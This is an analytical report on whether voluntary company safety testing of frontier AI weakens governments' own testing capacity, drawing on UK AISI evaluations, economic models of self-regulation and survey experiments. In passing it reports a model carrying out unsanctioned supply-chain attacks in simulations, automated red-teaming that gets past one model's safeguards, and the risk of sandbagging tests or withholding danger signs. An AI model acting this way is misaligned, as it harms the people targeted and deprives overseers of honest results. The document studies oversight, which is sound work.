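# Does industry-run safety evaluation crowd out state capacity to assess frontier AI?

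## What would it mean for company testing to crowd out government testing?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Since 2023, several governments have set up their own testing bodies. Company testing could help those bodies by supplying methods, models and trained people. It could also leave them smaller than they would otherwise be, because a government that sees companies testing has less reason to pay for testers itself. Economists call this crowding out, although the textbook case runs in the other direction, with government borrowing displacing private investment.

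### How a test works and who runs it

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. One example is "The Last Ones", a simulated cyberattack built by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The testers give the model access to an imitation corporate network and tell it to attack. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that it would take people about 20 hours. The model gets a fixed budget of tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes, a rough measure of the computing power it uses), and the testers count the steps it completes. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the Anthropic model became the first to finish the whole attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22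 steps. UK AISI found that a later version of the model finished in 6 of 10. The imitation network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the scores are weak evidence of how it would perform against well-guarded targets.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. It can be open-ended. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes two approaches. Experts either work through the known steps of a particular crime with the model, or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model will go. *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025) discusses an automated variant, in which testers use prompts to get past one model's safeguards and then have it attack another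 model. Red-teaming is slow. In 2024, UK AISI allowed a few days for its automated checks and several weeks for assessments with full expert red-teaming.

A score of 22 steps out of 32 has no consequences by itself. Companies set the consequences in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all mention outside evaluators, but each company decides whether to use them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as saying they will use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as saying it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25 percent for third-party replication because the company commits to it only if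 its own leadership asks for it.

In principle, a developer, a private body or a government could run a test like The Last Ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes first-party evaluation by the developer, second-party evaluation by its contractors, and third-party evaluation by people with no commercial or contractual tie to it. For the question of crowding out, who sets the terms matters most. An outside assessor such as METR or Apollo Research is a separate organisation, but its work still counts as company testing if the developer sets the terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual situation, with frontier companies largely controlling what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what the public sees.

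### What a government needs in order to test

Public testing capacity is the staff, money, computing power, model access, legal powers and freedom to publish that a government itself has for assessing frontier AI. A shortage of any one can make the others ineffective.

Evaluation staff are scarce everywhere. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes together employ only a few hundred people full time on the safety evaluation of frontier AI. Testers need money to hire these people and to buy computing power, which affects test results. UK AISI found that raising the token budget on its simulated attacks from 10 million to 100 million improved models' performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A tester who can afford only the smaller budget will therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is.

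Testers get different levels of access to models. Some can only send questions and read the answers, while others get a version with weakened safeguards or a view of the model's internal workings. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers who share a single rate-limited connection with other testers and run out of time before the release. Governments can get better access. Five developers give the US Commerce Department's testing centre (now called CAISSI, formerly CAISI) access to models before release. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the agreements with three of them, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, allow testing in classified settings, and companies supply the centre with versions that have reduced safeguards.

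A government with legal powers could insist on such access, demand documents or delay a release, but few governments have those powers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Outside the European Union, they found no binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated, and almost every evaluation body they mapped lacked the power to act on its own findings. Freedom to publish also matters, because an unpublished finding cannot correct a company's public claims. UK AISI publishes findings about named models. In September 2026, it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

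A government can take part in testing and still lack most of this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces what each of ten public institutes did in three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Canada translated and annotated material and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, but the published records do not show it running a model in any of the three exercises. Outsiders cannot tell from those records whether Canada could have repeated the tests alone.

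Knight, a former senior adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, gave as the main reason for governments to pay for testing when companies already test that many independent researchers cannot afford the computing power for thorough safety work, and a government can. UK AISI's answer in 2024 put more weight on a public tester having no conflict of interest when it chooses what to test for.

Classified knowledge is a different kind of reason for government testing, because companies' good faith cannot substitute for it. To judge whether a model's answer would really help someone make a chemical weapon, the tester has to know which steps are hard and which answers are right, and governments keep that information secret because it could help someone make the weapon. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* therefore urges the US testing centre and the national laboratories to continue evaluations that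 use classified datasets on chemical and biological risks. Testing for cyberattack risks is similar, because intelligence agencies know things about hostile groups and their methods that they will not share widely. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of models' cyber abilities and gave the National Security Agency the final say on which models meet the threshold. The drawback of classified testing is that outsiders cannot check it.

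### A claim about what would otherwise have happened

Company testing crowds out government testing if public testing capacity ends up smaller, weaker or slower to develop than it would have been without company testing. If company testing instead makes public capacity larger, cheaper or more effective, the two are complements. Nobody can observe the capacity a government would have had if companies had not tested, and this is the source of most of the difficulty in the subject.

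A public testing body's growth is therefore weak evidence about whether company testing is crowding it out. Crowding out can occur even if the body hires more people every year, if alarmed politicians would have built a bigger one sooner without company testing. Company testing can also complement a tiny body that would not exist without the companies' methods and models. The six components of capacity can move in opposite directions, for example if model access improves while legal powers weaken. Company testing may also change what public testers study without changing how many there are. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it prefers areas where government has special expertise and where it will not duplicate work done elsewhere.

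The answer also depends on what company testing is compared with. If companies had never tested, governments would have had to invent the methods themselves and might have started later. If companies had tested in private and promised nothing in public, the methods would still exist, but without the reassurance that gives governments an excuse to wait. Crowding out is therefore more plausible when the comparison is with the second case.

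*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that effective private regulation may crowd out public regulation and stifle the growth of state capacity in AI. It also acknowledges that private effort sometimes complements public regulation, as when insurers lobbied for a legal requirement to fit airbags. A smaller public body would not always be a loss, because if company tests were complete and honest, a government that declined to repeat them might simply be saving money.

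Weak public capacity can easily be mistaken for crowding out when it has another cause. The government may never have wanted testers, for example. Schwab and colleagues point out that much AI policy in the twenty jurisdictions they cover aims to secure a fair share of the benefits through computing power, skills and domestic industry, and that many governments find this more pressing than the risks. In that case, C₀ is also near zero and company testing has displaced nothing.

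A government may also want testing capacity but lose it because of a budget cut, a change of administration or a preference for secrecy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and did not release it. This reduces openness, but a government can have reasons for hiding its methods that are unrelated to what companies test.

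Some government bodies are harder to classify because they have staff, money and computers but see unreleased models only when companies let them. Britain's is one. As of early 2026, Parliament had passed no law to make evaluation mandatory, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Such capacity is real, though a company could end its cooperation. Voluntary access crowded out state capacity if ministers would otherwise have passed a law and gained legal powers, but not if they would otherwise have had no access, because then the companies' cooperation gave them a working institute.

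### Four tests for the evidence

Because C₀ cannot be observed, the evidence has to be indirect. It can be tested in four ways: by looking at timing, examining stated reasons, comparing countries, and tracking the movement of staff, money and access.

Company testing can crowd out government testing only if the government had planned some, so the first evidence to check is timing. If a government has a bill or a hiring round under way, and it stalls within months of companies making voluntary commitments, with no election or fiscal squeeze in between, that would be evidence of crowding out. A plan that went ahead on schedule, or that had stalled before the commitments, would be evidence against it. But companies may make commitments because they expect a law, so a bill that was always going to fail can look as if the commitments stopped it.

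The United States offers a chance to apply this test. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on September 29, 2026, under which the companies would adopt internal controls and hire an external auditor, among other steps. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Congress already had a bill before it, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July. As Kalkar and colleagues describe the bill, organisations licensed through the Commerce Department would assess large developers every six months. If the bill dies and legislators point to the accord, the timing will be evidence of crowding out. If Congress instead writes the accord's steps into law and gives officials the means to check them, the timing will be evidence of complementarity.

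Officials' stated reasons, when they exist, are the most direct evidence of whether crowding out has occurred. A budget office that cuts a testing programme because companies already do the work comes close to admitting it. Declining to build public testing for lack of money, or for fear of slowing the industry, suggests a different cause, and citing company test results as a reason to build more is evidence of complementarity. But people also choose the reasons they give for how they will sound. Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing" on the day of the accord, which sounds like an explicit statement of crowding out. On the same day, NPR reports, he also promised never to stifle the technology's growth and described a race with China that would have one winner. A president with those views might have declined to build up public testing whatever the companies did, in which case the self-policing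 justified his decision but did little to cause it. Internal documents from before an announcement are better evidence than remarks made after it.

Comparing countries of similar wealth is one way to test for crowding out. If the governments that rely most on company testing have the weakest public testing bodies, that would support the claim. Finding that the governments with the closest ties to developers have the strongest testers would weaken it, as would finding that governments that ignore company testing have built just as little testing capacity as those that rely on it. The test is blunt because the same few companies sell the same models nearly everywhere, so company testing hardly varies between countries, and only governments' reliance on it does. A government may also rely on company testing because it has no testers of its own, which would reverse cause and effect. And ten public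 institutes are too few for statistical analysis.

The movement of staff, money and access can show whether company testing is crowding out government testing. There are only a few hundred specialists, so a few departures can empty a government team. If crowding out were happening, testers would leave for companies or their chosen assessors while public posts stayed vacant, budgets would move from public salaries to private contracts, or developers would refuse a government the access they already give a private assessor. Movement the other way would suggest that the two kinds of testing complement each other. Single cases prove neither, because people go in both directions. For example, Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, joined the US AI Safety Institute early on, and Knight left it for Scale AI, a private firm that tests models.

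It is hard to tell whether some transfers build public capacity. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scale released DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. The government gained a tool, and public capacity grew if its own chemists learned enough from the work to build the next one. If they have to go back to Scale each time the models outgrow the test, the government's capacity lasts only as long as the contract.

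## How could voluntary testing weaken a government's reasons to build its own?

A government that can get a chemistry test from Scale has less reason to hire chemists who could write one. Economists worked out most of the logic behind this worry by studying polluting factories. They described preemption by self-regulation, in which firms voluntarily restrain themselves to reduce demand for public rules. (Lawyers use "preemption" to mean federal law displacing state law.) Company testing could also hold back public testing in ways that matter less for factories. Companies compete with governments for a small pool of evaluators, can withdraw access to their models, and choose what gets measured. Officials may also come to believe that the necessary testing is already being done.

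### Just enough restraint

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models politics as a market that citizens must pay to enter, because people who want a rule have to find each other, raise money, learn the subject and lobby. Firms move first and choose how far to restrain themselves. Citizens then decide whether to organise, and if they do, the government sets a rule under pressure from both sides. A firm that foresees this only has to give citizens enough that what they would still gain from a rule is no larger than the cost of organising. This resembles the way an established firm keeps a rival out of a market by making entry unprofitable, except that here firms keep citizens out by treating them better.

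Suppose public testing would be worth 10 to citizens and campaigning for it would cost them 4, so a successful campaign would leave them with a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily offer testing worth 6 to citizens, citizens have no reason to campaign and are as well off as if they had campaigned and won. The companies are better off, provided their own testing costs them less than complying with the government's version would. Maxwell and colleagues derive conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once the costs of political campaigning are counted. In this example, the government never builds its testing body, so voluntary testing crowds out state capacity, but without making citizens or companies worse off.

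Now suppose that the companies' testing looks worth 6 but is worth only 2. Citizens still don't campaign, because they can act only on what they see. They end up with 2 when a campaign would have left them with 6, so they lose 4. This can happen without anyone lying, as long as citizens cannot tell good testing from poor testing.

The amount of voluntary testing needed to stop a campaign for public testing also depends on the other numbers. Suppose citizens value public testing at 10. If organising costs 8, voluntary testing worth 2 is enough. If organising costs 4 but the campaign has only an even chance of success, citizens can expect a net gain of 1, so voluntary testing worth 1 is enough. Where public rules were unlikely anyway, then, companies need to offer very little, and they displace very little. If a scare leads citizens to value public testing at 15, a campaign that costs 4 and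 is sure to succeed would leave them with 11, so companies have to offer that much.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory against data on toxic chemicals. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that this growth led firms to cut their releases. This is evidence that the threat of regulation leads firms to restrain themselves. Crowding out also requires that this restraint make regulation less likely, which the finding does not establish. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz have since tested that second step in experiments.

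Political opposition could also explain why a government has a voluntary AI accord and few testers of its own. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, models a similar case, in which voluntary agreements are weak tools that governments may use when political opposition makes a pollution tax impossible. The agreement then doesn't displace the tax, because the same opposition leads to both the weak agreement and the lack of a tax.

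### When testing looks better than it is

In the example, citizens lose only because company testing seems to be worth more than it is. Companies are well placed to create that impression, even by accident, because they choose what gets measured. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* looks at the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit. Under these commitments, companies define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard and interpret the results.

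*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four scenarios for governing the use of trained models and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. It considers twenty mechanisms, such as ways to prove which model is running. Self-regulation strongly helps one of them and blocks three, all of which need a trusted outside verifier, which a self-regulating industry lacks. These ratings are the paper's judgements, not measurements, and they apply to self-regulation without an independent certifier.

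What companies choose to test affects what governments build, because legislators tend to fund work on dangers they have heard about. If companies test whether a model can help make a biological weapon but do not test for some other danger, only the biological weapon test can produce an alarming score. A public body that starts by borrowing the companies' tests will also miss the other danger.

The size of the gap depends on what outsiders can see for themselves. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) objects to assuming that government will do better than companies, and points out that self-regulation sometimes works, especially when users can see the improvement and want it. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, anyone can look up how often a chatbot invents facts, and reviewers report on faulty code, but business customers find it very hard to judge the risks of deploying a complex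 system widely. Dangerous capabilities are even harder to see from outside. An ordinary user can't find out whether a model would help someone culture a pathogen. So the conditions that help self-regulation work well are mostly missing for the tests that governments care about most.

A company could also get a reassuring result by sandbagging, which means deliberately making its model perform poorly on a test. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open questions how a government could prevent this and whether companies would tell it about signs of danger they found. A government without its own testers would struggle to check whether a company had sandbagged a test or withheld such signs.

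### What officials conclude

A government with a budget to balance can easily postpone creating a testing body if someone else seems to be doing its work, even though officials usually know more than citizens and should be harder to reassure. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, made this argument against SB 813, a California bill that would have shielded AI developers from lawsuits over harmful uses of their models if they met the standards of a private regulator licensed by the state's attorney general. In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, Leicht predicted that under such a scheme governments would have less and less incentive to understand the technology in detail, and that lawmakers would grow complacent.

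Leicht argues in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that pressing problems persuade governments to act. If one public agency dealt with both today's ordinary harms and the worst possible ones, public pressure over the ordinary harms would lead the government to fund skills the agency would need in an emergency. If private bodies take over the ordinary work, that pressure no longer builds public capacity. The government still needs the skills, however, because it can spot a model that calls for intervention only by examining the commercial models that precede it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that much of the most advanced evaluation will always happen inside companies, but that regulators also need testing practice of their own to audit those companies.

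Leicht was writing about licensed private regulators, which would probably reassure officials more than companies' own tests do. The argument is also a prediction, and Leicht gives no example of a government that cut its AI testing because private bodies were doing it. Leicht accepts private governance as long as the state expands its own capacity at the same time.

Even officials who already have regulatory powers can become complacent. Innes and Sam (2008), writing about voluntary cuts in pollution, say one possible reason firms volunteer is to face fewer inspections and enforcement actions. If that works, officials inspect less often even though the law remains in force.

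### Why delay costs more when capacity is slow to build

Maxwell and colleagues study whether a rule arrives, and Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, also study when. In their model, activists can boycott a firm, a regulator can impose a rule at some administrative cost, and the firm can restrain itself. If the firm does so, the regulator saves that cost. The regulator therefore has reason to wait for a while, and a firm that knows this need not hurry either, so the possibility of self-regulation also causes delay.

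Egorov and Harstad predict that when there is an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to preempt public rules, and the mixture of activism and self-regulation benefits firms and harms activists. Activists gain when there is no active regulator, because firms then restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts. Egorov and Harstad say these predictions are consistent with the United States having more self-regulation and activism, and Europe more public regulation.

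Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* describes how Anthropic decided on its own in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely, because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. No regulator had the authority to require this, and no government could have stopped a wide release. On Egorov and Harstad's account, voluntary restraint leaves the public better off in such a case because no regulator was ready to step in. Their warning about delay applies to governments that can act but are putting it off.

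A short wait for a rule may do little harm, because officials can sometimes write one quickly once they see the need, but testing capacity can take longer to build. Suppose, in another invented case, that a dangerous model will appear in year four, although nobody knows this yet. A government that can pass an emergency rule in three months can wait until the danger is visible and lose only those three months. But if a testing body needs three years to hire its staff, equip secure laboratories and learn from its first mistakes, the government must start in year one to have it ready in year four. If the government waits until the danger is visible, the testing body won't be ready until year seven.

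Some of this capacity may take less than three years to build. UK AISI, founded in November 2023, was publishing lessons from its evaluations by October 2024. At that speed, the late government would have its testers in year five. But legal powers and classified laboratories can take longer than a first round of hiring, and a year is a long time in AI development. The administrative cost the government saves by waiting is also small compared with the possible damage, so the case for waiting in Egorov and Harstad's model looks weaker for testing capacity than for an ordinary rule.

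### Competing for staff and depending on access

Companies, outside assessors and governments all recruit from the same few hundred specialists. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that virtually all the relevant expertise is in industry. When companies expand their testing, they try to hire more of these people, and government pay scales make it hard to match the offers. This shrinks public capacity if the evaluators would otherwise have joined a government institute. But if they would have spent those years making models more capable, public capacity doesn't shrink, and it may grow later when people trained in company testing move to public jobs.

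Dean Ball, whose proposal for private regulators Leicht was answering, doubts that recruitment is a special problem for governments. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the British and American institutes had by most accounts hired capable experts, and treats finding staff as a difficulty for any body that oversees AI. Among the drawbacks particular to government, it lists public debt, which makes ambitious new programmes hard to fund. If Ball is right, unfilled posts at a public institute may be due more to its budget than to company hiring. Two well-known institutes in rich countries are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and a smaller country may find it much harder to recruit.

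Voluntary testing also leaves governments dependent on companies for access to models. According to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, companies produced nearly 90 percent of the world's most notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier. Public testers therefore work mostly on models they don't own. When companies share these models voluntarily, ministers don't have to fight for a law requiring access, but officials may hesitate to push for legal powers or publish a harsh finding because they could lose access to the next model.

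Voluntary testing can create what economists call a hold-up problem, where people invest too little in something because another party can later destroy its value. A finance ministry has reason to hesitate before paying for laboratories that would stand idle if two or three companies withdrew from voluntary testing.

### The case against evaluation regimes

Gabriel Alfour makes the argument directly about AI in the post "Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad". Alfour co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture and, according to Clearer Thinking, advises the policy nonprofit ControlAI. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI Capabilities* summarises the central point, which is that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone is required to act on them, and that no meaningful regulation yet stops or restricts a model because of its test results. Alfour adds that evaluation takes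 money and talent away from campaigning for the laws that would make evaluation useful.

Alfour also argues that evaluation shifts the burden of proof to outsiders, who must show that a particular model is dangerous, when companies ought to show that their work is safe. Outside assessors are not independent either, in Alfour's view, because they work on the companies' terms and share staff and social circles with them.

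Alfour counts UK AISI among the evaluators, alongside METR and Apollo Research, and thinks that all testing, including public testing, displaces law. This claim is broader than crowding out in the sense used so far. It still bears on public testing capacity, which includes legal powers. But a reader who accepted the whole argument would want the government to forbid dangerous development rather than hire more testers.

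*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) makes the milder argument that organisations should move some of their effort from measurement to other work. Its main example is METR, which tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It reports that an article in *The Atlantic* used METR's results as evidence that AI is not a financial bubble, and that two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia recommended AI's performance on long tasks as the exponential curve to bet on. Numbers that METR collects to warn about catastrophe can thus encourage investment. One commenter on Alfour's post also worried that an official who hears that a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe may relax and later regret it.

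Other commenters thought that Alfour had the order of events backwards. They argued that legislators find it hard to require a test nobody knows how to run, whereas if evaluators and methods already exist, a law only has to make a voluntary practice compulsory. Paul Christiano had made a similar argument in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* in October 2023, before joining the US AI Safety Institute. ("Responsible scaling policy" is Anthropic's name for its safety framework.) Christiano wrote that voluntary frameworks are no substitute for regulation but make it easier to achieve, because officials can learn from them what companies already do, serious precautions come to seem legitimate, and regulators can draw on the experience gained. Christiano acknowledged not being a policy expert and would have had "significant reservations" about the frameworks if they made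 regulation harder. A critic replied that the frameworks create a perception of safety without the safety, and Christiano had already conceded that the word "responsible" could have that effect.

To put this reply in terms of the worked example, suppose company testing produces methods and trained people that cut the cost of a campaign for public testing from 4 to 1. The campaign now leaves citizens with 9, so voluntary testing that looks worth 6 no longer stops it. Company testing can therefore reduce demand for a public tester by making citizens more comfortable, while also lowering the cost of campaigning for one. Alfour and Christiano disagree about which effect is larger, and neither offers a measurement.

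Alfour's critics also pointed out that some laws exist. The European Union's AI Act has a code of practice that calls for external evaluation, and California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI. One critic said evaluators had helped get such laws passed, which would be the opposite of crowding out, but gave no evidence. These laws address only part of the complaint, because a duty to evaluate a model does not by itself stop anyone from releasing it.

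The critics' reply is more convincing on the burden of proof. Legislators usually restrict an activity only after someone persuades them that it is dangerous, and test results help with that. The US drug regulator did not gain the power to demand proof that new medicines work until 1962, after a disaster, and it had earlier, weaker laws to build on.

Alfour's claim about diverted effort is harder to judge. It holds only if the people and money now in evaluation would otherwise have gone into campaigning. That may be true of some donors, but it seems less likely for engineers who like building tests, or for a government that already has a testing budget.

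### Which assumptions fit frontier AI

The assumption that citizens find it hard to organise fits AI testing well, because the benefits of public testing would be spread across a whole population, most of the harms have not happened, and the subject is technical. The assumption that citizens may misjudge what they are getting from voluntary testing also fits. If they do misjudge it, they are worse off when voluntary testing preempts public testing, which would otherwise be harmless.

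The assumption that companies make a single joint offer fits frontier AI less well. If one developer's careful testing reassures the public, its rivals benefit without doing the same testing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes this free-riding on a shared reputation and predicts that it will leave safety effort too low. Companies that cannot coordinate may do too little to satisfy the public, and then the campaign for rules goes ahead. But coordination is easier among a handful of leading developers than it was among thousands of factories, and the developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

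Companies may sometimes want rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two developers who contribute to the same AI product, one after the other. As in a prisoner's dilemma, each invests less than would be best for both. A legal minimum slightly above what each would have chosen leaves both better off because it commits them both, so rational developers might ask for one. But this result holds only for sufficiently small increases, and it gives no reason to think that companies would welcome a public tester with the power to block a release. Companies may also support tighter standards because these can raise rivals' costs, as Innes and Sam mention. A company with a large testing team might want its own practice to become law.

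The assumption that companies test in order to ward off rules looks weakest in the United States. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* records that Executive Order 14179 revoked earlier orders that had set federal safety requirements for AI. The leading companies kept testing even though the threat of federal rules had fallen, so they must have other reasons, such as customers, lawsuits, state laws or fear of what their AI systems can do. Testing done for those reasons can still reassure the public, so it could crowd out state capacity without anybody intending it. But companies would then have no reason to offer exactly enough testing to stop a campaign, as they do in the model.

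Finally, the theory treats public regulation as something a country either gets or does not get, but public testing capacity has several parts. Schwab and colleagues found that states are building capacity to evaluate AI faster than they are creating duties on companies to be evaluated. Canada, for example, has committed to expanding its safety institute. If company testing lowered demand for every kind of public oversight, staff and budgets should be lagging along with legal duties. The pattern fits better with a narrower effect, in which voluntary testing reduces the pressure on lawmakers to bind companies while governments keep hiring. But the same pattern would also appear if governments simply found it easier to fund a laboratory than to confront the companies.

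## Do voluntary programmes reduce support for government action?

The claim that company testing takes pressure off lawmakers depends on people wanting less regulation once they hear that firms are restraining themselves. Researchers have tested this in survey experiments by telling people about a voluntary programme and measuring whether their support for a law changes. Nearly all of these experiments concern the environment or working conditions, and their results conflict.

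### Bans on tuna, plastic and pesticides

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, surveyed three groups that often demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Some of the activists came from the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, which emailed a random sample of its members, donors and subscribers to its political alerts. In late 2013, 2,374 of them completed the survey. The other activists had signed an online climate change petition that the researchers co-sponsored. The researchers later emailed 10,710 signers, and 16 percent responded. The survey of officials served as a pilot for CivicPulse, a panel of American local officials.

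Their *Supporting Information* (2018) sets out the questions, which covered six issues. On bluefin tuna, respondents read that stocks were very low and that a ban on sales would cost jobs, then said whether the government should impose one. They then answered the same question supposing that all tuna companies had voluntarily agreed not to fish in part of the species' waters. In a further scenario, only half of the companies had agreed. Some respondents read that the companies would stay out of 40 percent of the waters, which the researchers called a deep programme, and others read 20 percent, a shallow one. The other questions concerned a fuel-economy requirement of 60 miles per gallon and bans on genetically modified food, plastic packaging, neonicotinoid insecticides, and wind turbines in places where they might kill birds.

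The shallow programmes required little of firms. Insecticide makers only had to offer farmers free training in safe use, slightly more than the labelling the law already required. Car makers had to reach 40 miles per gallon in every new car, while existing rules required a fleet average of 38 to 39. But Malhotra and colleagues found that relatively modest programmes still made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation.

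Malhotra (2019) reported simulations based on the project. Without self-regulation, the side that wanted regulation dominated in 68 percent of cases. That figure fell to 16 percent when every company joined a shallow programme, and to 4 percent when every company joined a deep one. These percentages measure how often that side dominated in the simulations, not how many people changed their minds. Where opinion is evenly divided, a fairly small shift can reverse the result in many cases.

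The effect depended on how many firms took part. In the 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported it only when nearly all companies in an industry joined. In the published version, they say more cautiously that it was strongest when all did. How much the firms promised mattered less, and only the activists responded more when firms promised more. Malhotra concluded that greenwashing, in which firms make themselves look greener than they are, may work if a whole industry does it.

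That result is more troubling than the economic models would predict. In the models, citizens lose out when they cannot tell good self-regulation from poor. Here voters and officials read exactly what the firms would do and still gave it little weight. But respondents who saw the 20 percent figure did not see the 40 percent figure for comparison, and few people know how much of the tuna's range would be a lot.

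The design may also exaggerate the effect. People who answer a question and are then asked it again with one new fact may guess that the fact is supposed to change their answer. The scenarios also assume that the companies keep their word, whereas real voters have to judge whether they will.

### When company action increases support for a law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found in two studies that company announcements, such as a promise to sell only cage-free eggs, can increase support for legislation, although the effect differed with people's politics. They considered two predictions: people may decide that the private sector is handling the problem and no law is necessary, or the announcement may draw their attention to a problem that they now think the law should address. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support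 For Government Regulation?*, apparently describing the same work, call the increase moderate and say it appeared particularly among conservatives.

Dana and Nadler's findings may differ from those of Malhotra and colleagues partly because the two studies asked people about different kinds of laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice a company had just adopted. Hearing that a big company already does something suggests that it is affordable, and a law would then only make its competitors do the same. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules that went far beyond the voluntary programme, such as banning tuna sales when the companies had offered to fish in fewer places. The programme then looks like an alternative to the law.

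Laws on AI testing could be of either kind. A law requiring every developer to run the tests that the leading companies already run would resemble the egg law, and Dana and Nadler's result suggests that company testing could make it more popular. This would support Christiano's argument that voluntary frameworks make regulation easier to achieve. People are more likely to object to a public laboratory that repeats the companies' tests with its own staff, because the companies are already doing the work.

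The worry about crowding out is older than the experiments. Dana and Nadler trace it to writers including Tim Bartley (2005) and Timothy Werner (*Public Forces and Private Politics in American Big Business*, 2012). Dana and Nadler also say that scholars who studied how private governance affects regulation had focused on corporate lobbying and had rarely asked whether company action changes what voters want.

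Amengual and Bartley (2022) later tested this in *Global Markets, Corporate Assurances, and the Legitimacy of State Intervention*. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people read descriptions made of randomly combined features and researchers estimate the influence of each feature. According to the American Sociological Association's *Exploitation, Corporate Responsibility, or State Regulation?* (2022), 4,489 American adults read scenarios about products from abroad. Each scenario combined a product, a problem such as forced labour or toxic emissions, a statement from a campaign group and a statement from companies. Respondents thought state intervention less important when the companies said they were making relevant reforms, but not when the companies made statements about ethics, charity or community.

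Amengual and Bartley found that assurances of reform worked across political divides and regardless of how credible they were. Credibility mattered much more in Switzerland. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, surveyed 1,564 people around a national referendum on how Swiss firms behave in other countries. About 60 percent initially supported state intervention. Voluntary initiatives reduced that support, but only credible ones reduced it substantially. According to a summary of the team's research by NRP 73 (2021), a Swiss research programme, company efforts are unlikely to change support for regulation if someone accuses the firms of greenwashing. Swiss voters may have examined the companies' promises more closely because they were about to vote on the matter, unlike Amengual and Bartley's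 American respondents.

### A replication that found almost nothing

In two preregistered randomised studies with more than 2,800 people, Kim, Macey and Underhill tested the effects of claims that companies actually make. In the first study, only some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste. The researchers also varied whether participants heard that Coca-Cola supported a bottle-deposit bill, heard that it opposed the bill, or heard neither. The pledges improved the company's reputation for morality and credibility, but had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They also did not make Coca-Cola meaningfully better at persuading people for or against it.

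In their second study, Kim and colleagues chose conditions in which crowding out seemed most likely. They asked about neonicotinoid insecticides, the issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest effect. They described Walmart's efforts to restrict these insecticides and included an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. All participants also read arguments against regulation, so that opposing it would feel acceptable. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100, roughly a seventh of a standard deviation.

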